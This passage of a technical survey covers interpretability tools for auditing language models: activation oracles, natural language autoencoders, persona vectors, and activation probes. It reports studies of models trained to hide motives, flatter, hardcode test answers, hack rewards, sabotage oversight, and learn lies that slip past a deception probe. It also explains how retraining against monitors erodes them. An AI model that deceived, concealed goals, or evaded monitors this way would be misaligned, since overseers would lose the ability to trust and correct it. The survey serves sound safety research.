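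The two kinds of monitor can also work together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring and a model-based reviewer as the second. A reviewer can identify the action that caused concern for a human investigator to check, while a probe supplies only a score. A reviewer can also catch harm that an agent causes by mistake. A probe for knowing falsehoods would have nothing to detect there, because an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake can sincerely say that it did what the user asked.

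## Auditing exercises with tools that describe activations in words

A probe detects one thing, which someone has to choose before training it. The FIBS probes are trained to detect knowing falsehoods, so there is no reason to expect them to react to a model that quietly adds chocolate to every recipe. Auditors often don't know what kind of flaw they are looking for, and a tool that turns activations into sentences might reveal something nobody thought to ask about. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, such a tool produced references to Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. However, these tools are themselves language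 models and can make things up.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They insert recorded activations at placeholders in the copy's prompt, add a question such as "Does this text express a positive sentiment?", and train the copy to answer correctly. In most of the roughly one million training examples, the copy has to produce the words just before or after the recorded position, as Jakkli and colleagues (2026) note in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Nobody has to label these examples, because the text supplies the answers.

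Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on fine-tuned models whose activations the oracles had not been trained on. One model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it, and another had become misaligned through fine-tuning. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Activation Oracles*, reports that the oracles gave the best results on three of four such tasks.

An auditor can ask an oracle a new question without training anything, but the question may suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian, the oracle may output "yes" because that sounds plausible.

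Training on surrounding text causes another problem, called *text inversion*. An oracle that can recover the nearby words from an activation can answer many questions from those words alone. Its answers may then be correct but tell the auditor nothing that isn't already in the transcript.

Jakkli and colleagues designed tests in which recovering the nearby text wouldn't help. In one, Qwen 3 32B worked on maths problems, some of which lacked necessary information. The researchers picked 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in solutions to both complete and incomplete problems. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions of 53 fragments, and it never identified the missing information. The activations at those tokens may not have encoded whether the problem was complete, in which case no tool could have found it there.

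In another test, the researchers changed a model's earlier reasoning so that it would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens given to the oracle the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. The oracle detected when a user's stated preference had swayed the model's answer with an AUROC of only 0.60. In a separate check of 77 readings, 49.4% of its answers were vague or generic, and so hard to disprove.

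There was also evidence that oracles detect more than text. When Jakkli and colleagues steered the model weakly towards talking like a pirate, its output barely changed. A language model that read the output did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. Text inversion can't explain this result. However, a direction that researchers add may be easier to detect than one that arises in the model on its own.

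*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) responds to these criticisms with better training conversations, text that the target model wrote itself, activations from several layers and tokens, and a stronger injected signal. The developers say the new oracles are marginally more capable but substantially easier to use. Transluce, a research organisation, had already tried a different design in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang and colleagues, 2025). It compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a second module must answer from that list alone, so a reader can see which concepts the answer could have come from. The concepts became easier to interpret as the training data grew, but this doesn't show that the answers are true.

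More training can also make an oracle worse at reporting what a model is hiding. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a concept. For all five concepts tested, the oracle became worse at reporting the hidden concept but could still report others. Linear probes could still find the hidden concept in the activations, so the failure was in the oracle. If an auditor asks such an oracle about a secret, a "no" is therefore only weak evidence that the model isn't hiding it.

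### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders* in May 2026. They describe an activation without being asked a question, and they learn from unlabelled activations. Each consists of two modified copies of the target model, a *verbaliser* that turns an activation into text and a *reconstructor* that turns the text back into an activation. A training step works like this:

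1. Run the target model on some text and record the activation h at one token and one layer, scaled to length 1.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a token. The verbaliser writes several candidate descriptions.
3. Give each description to the reconstructor, which has no access to h or the original text. It outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Measure the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and reward the verbaliser more for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.
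5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its outputs move closer to h.

For example, suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbaliser writes two descriptions:

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| a rhyme about a rabbit | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |
| a recipe with carrots | (0, 1) | 0.40 |

Training makes the first description more likely. Researchers compare the autoencoder's average error over many activations with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4 and the autoencoder gives 0.1, the autoencoder explains 75% of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 60 to 80% on three Claude models.

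This reward does not require readable text, and when the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to this starting point. Some of the descriptions' style, and possibly some of their content, therefore comes from Claude's guesses.

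Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and recorded the activation at the line break. The verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit several times, although the model had not yet written the word. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's real activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, but the result is good evidence that the description reflected a plan that affected the next line.

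The same description also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

### Why accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description

For reconstruction to work, the verbaliser and the reconstructor only have to use each phrase for the same activations. Suppose the verbaliser writes "mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn to turn that phrase into a typical Joseon activation, and the error will be small even when the passage names no king. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, but not whether what the text says about it is true.

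A true statement can also earn no reward, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Suppose h is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must output a vector of length 1. Without a description, the average error is 2 whatever it outputs. A description that correctly rules out the last two options leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the reconstructor then outputs (1, 0), its error is equally likely to be 0 or 4, so the average is still 2 and the description earns no reward, although it halved the possibilities.

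To measure how much of the descriptions was made up, Lek and colleagues also had a language model split each one into claims and check them against the source text. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description had the right topic, a person's real name, but contained only the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

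These percentages don't measure how often a description is wrong about the model, because a correct claim that the model is planning to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word wasn't in the text yet. The descriptions contained enough information for another model, using them alone, to pick the true continuation of a passage from ten options 97 to 99% of the time.

Better reconstruction did not reduce invented claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In their alternative method, the reconstructor uses the description to clean up a noisy copy of the activation, which rewards information like that in the four-vector example. The method slowed the growth of invented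 content and kept much of the gain in usefulness.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to look for themes rather than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Both rules work for claims about the text, which auditors could check by reading it. Auditors need the tool for claims about what the model is thinking, but the researchers have no comparable test of whether the rules work for those.

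### A search for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their auditing exercise on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have dozens of odd habits and a hidden motive for them. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of *reward models*, the models that score replies during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

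The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models; finding odd habits was not enough.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it contained chocolate, and found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders had directions for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for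 the motive that connected them.

This is a real improvement, although the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The improvement also depended on choosing the right layer. The successful autoencoder was trained on activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located the relevant concept. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which an earlier grader had undervalued. They checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports.

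Training data was sometimes more useful than either tool. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no benefit. When agents could search all the training data, they did worse because they looked mainly in the later stages. In that case, the autoencoder did help.

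### AuditBench

A single planted flaw is a narrow test of a tool, because the tool may happen to suit that flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either evasive replies alone or evasive replies plus a penalty for confessing.

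The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used another model to write many openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to activations.

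The five tools that used the model's internals were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and the *logit lens*, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into predictions of the next token. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| documents | evasive replies only | +6.7 points |
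| conversations | evasive replies only | about 0 |
| documents | confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| conversations | confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

Access to internals made almost no difference on average, in large part because one of the five tools, steering the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. This implies that the other four tools averaged about three points above ordinary conversation. Activation oracles beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. In one set of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, they raised successes from 1 in 16 to 14 in 16, but two tools that only generated prompts reached 15.

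A tool can produce useful evidence and still not help the agent using it. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, which was close to the hidden behaviour of hardcoding test answers to fake solutions. The agent asked generic questions about coding and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better agents may use the same tools more effectively. They ran their tests before Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, so their results don't cover that method.

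All 14 behaviours also appear in the models' output, given the right prompt, which favours tools that generate many prompts. Descriptions of activations should have a greater advantage when a motive leaves few traces in the output, as in the reward-model exercise. But the success rates of the two exercises aren't comparable, because naming one behaviour in ten guesses is much easier than explaining the motive behind dozens of them.

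### Reading the activation or guessing

A correct description may come from the activation, from the text around it or from the describing model's own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues found an example of the last when they asked about events that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square killings. Qwen tends to withhold facts about these events. An oracle fine-tuned from Qwen supplied some of these facts, but it did so more readily when the researchers inserted no activations. The facts came from what Qwen had learned in training, and the fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship.

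The source of the descriptions is similarly ambiguous in the reward-model exercise. The researchers built the autoencoder from the flawed model, so the autoencoder's weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the autoencoder brought out this knowledge. The source hardly matters to an auditor looking for leads, who can test each one by questioning the model, but it matters a great deal for any claim that the model's activations represented reward models when it added the chocolate. Researchers could measure how often the verbaliser mentions reward models regardless of its input by giving it activations from an unrelated model or prompt.

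Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. Qwen did better from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text itself, under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. Its activations evidently held information that it couldn't report directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either input, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

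Descriptions have been less useful for explaining why a model did something. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, a judge had to decide from a description whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. The researchers knew whether it had because they had rerun the question without the hint. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method raised it.

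*Would this change your answer?* (2026) posed a broader version of the problem. An agent read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. It could consult an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times. Bazzani and Mossing report that the tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone, and suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better descriptions won't solve the problem, and an auditor who can run the model should change the prompt and observe the result.

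Other weaknesses look easier to fix. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from many layers and a summary of earlier tokens, then briefly rewarded it for claims that a judge could verify. Its claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. With longer training, descriptions of the model's unwritten steps in maths problems got worse even as reconstruction kept improving.

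A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Longer stretches made it steadily harder to detect a secret word that was prominent mainly at the start of the model's reply. They helped with fabricated records that ran over many tokens, until the stretch extended past the fabricated passage. An auditor who doesn't know what the model is hiding wouldn't know how long a stretch to average over.

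## Evidence from training runs

An auditor given a finished model has to work out what is wrong with it from its behaviour and activations. The developer who trained it also has the training data and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. The developer can compare activations between checkpoints to see what has changed. Readings of the model's activations can also help developers screen data before the model trains on it. A third, much more controversial use is to make such a reading part of what training optimises, which may make it an unreliable check on the resulting model.

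### From a description to a direction

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model turns the description into instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out.
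2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that clearly show the trait or clearly lack it.
3. For each answer they keep, the researchers average the activations over its tokens, leaving out the prompt.
4. They subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. This gives one vector for each layer.

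A persona vector is the difference between mean activations computed over whole answers. Like the 2023 honesty vector, a persona vector for evil could partly represent the instruction given to the model, in this case to behave badly. The averages leave out the instruction's tokens, but the instruction is still in the model's context while it generates the answer.

The method also depends on the model showing the trait at least sometimes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that when the standard procedure fails, researchers can sometimes recover the direction by using a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model.

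### Watching a model change

To measure how fine-tuning has changed a trait, a developer runs the same prompts through the model before and after. The shift is the difference between the average activations, projected onto the persona vector v:

shift = (average after − average before)·v

Suppose the trait's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the average activation before training is (1, 1). If training moves the average to (2, 3), the difference is (1, 2) and the shift along v is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. If training moves it to (3, −0.5) instead, the difference is (2, −1.5) and the shift is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The average activation changes more in the second case, but none of the change is along the trait's direction.

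Chen and colleagues found that shifts along a persona vector correlated strongly with changes in how much the model expressed the trait after fine-tuning, whether or not the training data was meant to produce those changes. Developers can't determine from this correlation how large a shift should lead them to stop a particular training run.

Comparing checkpoints also requires the direction to keep its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. In the open model Apertus-8B, persona vectors appeared early in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and remained stable afterwards. Vectors from very early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model. At some checkpoints, though, the researchers could not build a vector because the model's output was incoherent or never showed the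 trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* leaves open whether its map of a model's traits would still hold after fine-tuning.

### Screening data and steering during training

A developer can also project training examples onto a persona vector before using them. A high projection on its own is a poor warning, because some prompts call for unpleasant text. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the answer in the training data with the answer the model would have given anyway. In this invented example, v is the vector for evil:

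| Training example | Projection of training answer | Projection of model's own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a villain's speech for a story | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| a cruel reply to someone asking for advice | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The first example has the higher projection, but training on it would barely change the model, while training on the second would make the model crueler. The comparison makes screening slower, since the model has to write an answer to every prompt, which takes much more time than reading an existing one.

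Screening also leaves in the harmful examples that the vector fails to detect. If a dataset contains 1,000 harmful examples and the screen removes 900, the remaining 100 are the ones the vector scored as harmless. A developer who later checks the trained model with the same vector may miss the effect of those examples for the same reason, so it makes sense to check with something other than that vector.

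Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to limit the change during training, by adding the unwanted direction to the activations. Suppose the training answers come from a model whose average projection along the persona vector v is 3, while the model being trained has a projection of 0. Ordinary training would tend to adjust the weights until the projection approached 3. If the researchers add 3v throughout training, the projection is already 3, so matching the training answers requires little change to the weights in that respect. When the researchers stop adding the vector after training, the projection returns to about 0. In real training the cancellation is less exact, and the model can still learn any part of the trait that the vector doesn't capture.

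The method takes little compute, at least on small models. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) used it on 4,681 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written when instructed to be evil, selected for showing the trait most strongly. The researchers froze the original weights and the vector, and trained only small added modules. Each run took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

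Extracting a persona vector starts with naming a trait. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a similar direction by looking for what had changed most in models with *emergent misalignment*, which is broad bad behaviour learned from narrow bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

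The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and picked the 1,000 directions whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered with each of these and narrowed the list to ten. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

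Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character in pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad car advice rewarded in fine-tuning more likely, but it also makes the model behave badly in other contexts. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the chain of thought of some reasoning models that the researchers had trained to give wrong answers.

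The rise in the toxic persona's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. That perfect score is partly a product of selection, because the researchers had chosen the direction using nine of the misaligned models. They then tested it on mixtures of good and bad training data, which is closer to how a developer would use it:

| Training data | Toxic persona clearly more active | Behavioural tests show misalignment |
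|---|---|---|
| insecure code | at 5% bad examples | at 75% |
| subtly wrong health advice | at 5% | at 25% |

The models trained on 5% bad data still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. But each mixture was a separate training run, so nobody observed the reading along the direction rise before the same model misbehaved. The 5% models may have misbehaved too rarely for 44 prompts to show it, or they may have been harmless, in which case an alarm about them would have been false. Either way, the reading correctly indicated that the data contained bad examples.

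Another model, which OpenAI had trained to cheat on coding problems, provides better evidence that the direction can give early warning. It also scored 0% on the main misalignment tests, but its toxic persona direction was more active than before. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the direction had detected a problem that the main tests missed.

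Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew what behaviour to look for, an ordinary grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was short. When they ranked the directions using only the training data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100. A developer could plausibly read 100 descriptions, but would have to guess which mattered.

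A developer could reasonably act on a weak warning if the remedy took little work, as it did here. Training the insecure-code model on another 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Similar training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code, so the training may have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without removing its cause.

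*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) makes an early warning more plausible. It reports similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

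*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before creating any misaligned model, and compared their effects with those of random directions. This avoids the selection problem in OpenAI's test, because a developer could choose the directions before training starts. Neither study establishes how often such a direction would raise a false alarm in ordinary training. Measuring that would require many harmless training runs and an alarm threshold fixed in advance.

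### Preference training with a lie detector

In *preference training*, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the model learns to produce replies like the preferred ones. People who can't recognise a lie may reward it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a probe could help.

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, one truthful reply and one deceptive reply. In one example, a log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They count a reply as deceptive only if it contradicts the background information, so they avoid most of the difficulty of establishing what the model believes.

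They trained a logistic probe on 5% of the examples, using the activation at the last token in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They then used the probe to help label the other 95%. In the simulated scheme, flagged replies go to an expensive reviewer who recognises lies, and the rest go to a cheap reviewer who prefers undetected lies to the truth. The reward is 1 for a truthful reply, 2 for a lie the probe misses, and −1 for a lie it catches. The chance of preferring an undetected lie to the truth is therefore e²/(e² + e), or about 73%.

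The experiment compares two training methods. With GRPO, the model writes several replies to each question and learns from their scores. With DPO, it learns only from fixed pairs of replies that it did not write during training. These are the results for three of the trained models, on 100 prompts each:

| Method | Lies caught by the probe during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
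| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of the model's replies when the probe caught less than about 70% of lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the probe got worse but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

Training against a monitor can make it less reliable. In the GRPO runs, the model must have learned to tell lies that the probe tended to miss, because a lie chosen at random would have earned less than telling the truth. If the probe catches a share p of lies, a random lie earns 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average, which is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever p is above one third. When p is 57%, a random lie earns only 0.29.

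The third condition was a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which Cundy and Gleave had first fine-tuned on the preferred replies. Strengthening this penalty brought the rate of deception towards zero when the probe caught about 68% of lies, but made much less difference when the probe caught 91%. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of relevant lies, fixed training examples, a strong penalty, and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

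These conditions may be hard to meet in practice. The probe was trained on data from the same source as the replies it labelled, and probes for deception have often done much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, because training for reasoning models tends to use weaker ones. They found no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models. The GPT-4o judge that counted the lies agreed with human labels 91% of the time, which makes the difference between 8% and 15% uncertain but not the jump to 93%.

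### Training on what a model expresses or relies on

In Cundy and Gleave's setup, the probe affects training only through the labels. Developers can also include an internal reading in the objective itself. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, from Goodfire, writes this as

total loss = task loss + λ × violation

where λ sets how much a violation matters. A violation can be something the model *expresses*, such as harmful content, or something it *relies on*, such as an applicant's gender when it scores a job application. The two can come apart. To refuse a harmful request, for example, a model has to rely on recognising harm without expressing it.

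Suppose a model scores applicants as a × experience + b × gender. In its training data, everyone who was hired is an experienced man (1, 1), and everyone who was rejected is an inexperienced woman (0, 0). These three scoring rules all fit the data perfectly:

| Weight on experience, a | Weight on gender, b | Task loss | Penalty, b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

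The penalty pushes training toward the first rule, but the data doesn't. An outside judge reading one application and its score couldn't tell which rule had produced the score.

The Goodfire researchers applied this kind of penalty to language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that were learning flattery from preference data. The penalty reduced flattery without any change to the data, and the models kept their general abilities. Methods that changed only the data or the ordinary loss had failed. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used the scores of probes for invented facts as a reward for training a model. Invented facts fell by 58%, but part of that drop came from generating 32 candidates and choosing the best, rather than from training.

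In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitor-based interventions against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it. They found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. With careful design, some of their interventions kept reward hacking at its level before training.

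### The argument over training on internal readings

Many safety researchers object to using internal readings in training because it sacrifices an independent check. If a developer trains a model until a deception probe stops flagging it, the lack of flags no longer shows that the model is honest. Developers who train only on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and the activations, but training on the activations leaves them with fewer independent checks. The chain of thought is also becoming less informative, which *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives as a reason why Anthropic's team now considers monitoring activations more urgent.

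Researchers who defend training on internal measures reply that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that whether internal measures are worse than behavioural ones is an open question. Some goals are easier to specify internally. For example, a developer may want a model to behave well for the right reasons, but behaviour alone may not reveal whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. These researchers also point out that activations support many kinds of monitor, which need not all fail together, and that nobody has yet shown that activation monitors are good enough to serve as the final test of a model.

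Much therefore depends on whether other monitors still work after training, and the Goodfire results are fairly encouraging. In most settings, researchers could recover the concept by fitting a new linear probe to the trained model. The original probe also stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a reward. In an experiment on harmful replies, a fixed direction applied to a frozen copy of the original model reduced harm more than continually updated probes did at the same level of usefulness. It also left the trained model easier to monitor.

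Goodfire has a commercial interest in this approach, and the models it used were much smaller than the leading ones. Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples of the behaviour in the trained model, which the researchers had because they designed the experiment. A developer whose old probe has stopped flagging the behaviour may not know that there are still examples to label.

Keeping a separate monitor out of training helps only if developers also limit how they use its results. Suppose a monitor misses a flawed model 10% of the time, and a developer keeps retraining until a version passes. If every version is flawed and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Choosing a version this way removes most of the monitor's value as a check, even though no version was trained against it.

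Anthropic described a policy meant to prevent this in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company treats its monitoring and audits as a test set and doesn't train against them or use them to refine a fix. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to develop the fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third source.

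Anthropic reported no training against activation monitors, but it reported two exceptions for the chain of thought. Filters with access to the reasoning had screened some training data from earlier models. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error had also exposed the reasoning to the code that assigned rewards. Anthropic was unsure how much this had affected the model's reasoning. The same error had also occurred in the training of two earlier Claude models.

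## Measurements from systems that screen users' requests

Companies also use probes to catch users who misuse a model, for example by asking for help with a cyberattack. Some of the evidence comes from live services, where companies can measure what monitoring costs and how often it interrupts users.

### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Such conversations include both requests for harmful help and ordinary requests for medical or investment advice, so an alarm means only that a conversation deserves a closer look.

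All the training data was synthetic. GPT-4o generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages that a user might send in each one, varying the tone, length and language. The researchers discarded ambiguous messages and those that a simple word-counting classifier could label from giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The six test datasets came from other sources and included medical notes, messages about mental health and conversations in which an assistant used software tools.

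The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to use alone when false alarms directly affect users. Even these figures may be too high, because GPT-4o both wrote the training data and labelled the test data, and the researchers dropped test cases that it found ambiguous. Human annotators mostly agreed with its labels on the remaining cases, but a real service also has to handle ambiguous ones.

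The probe's great advantage is again cost, since it needs about a millionth of the computation of a text monitor with 8 billion parameters.

The probe improved significantly when the researchers added 32 labelled conversations from the setting where it would run. With more of these conversations, it outperformed a text monitor built by prompting Llama 3.3 70B. This comparison favours the probe, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the text monitors on the same examples. The synthetic data was still useful when they had 256 real examples.

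Most services have plenty of harmless conversations and very few confirmed bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this imbalance on spam and honesty tasks in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025). When bad examples were scarce, probes trained with many harmless examples worked better on average than probes trained with equal numbers of each.

Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency". It could also give a high-stakes request a lower score when the request came after a harmless one. This depends partly on how the probe combines token scores.

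### From token scores to one decision

A probe can score every token, but an operator needs one decision about the whole conversation. The simplest method is to average the scores, but that can hide a short harmful passage, just as it can hide a short lie. An *attention probe* instead computes a second number, a, for each token and uses it to decide how much the token's score, s, should count:

final score = Σ exp(a)s / Σ exp(a)

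Other methods score the text by its worst part. One keeps a moving average, combining each new score with the previous average, and takes the highest value the average reaches. Another averages the scores within every short window of consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

Suppose ten consecutive tokens in the middle of a prompt score +5 and the rest score −1. In this example, the attention probe gives each of the ten tokens 55 times the weight of any other token, and the moving average weights the new score and the previous average equally.

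| Method | Prompt of 100 tokens | Prompt of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 4.16 | −0.69 |
| Highest moving average | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| Highest ten-token window | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean misses the harmful passage in both prompts. Attention detects it in the short prompt but not in the long one, where thousands of harmless tokens, each with little weight, together outweigh it. Length does not affect the last two methods.

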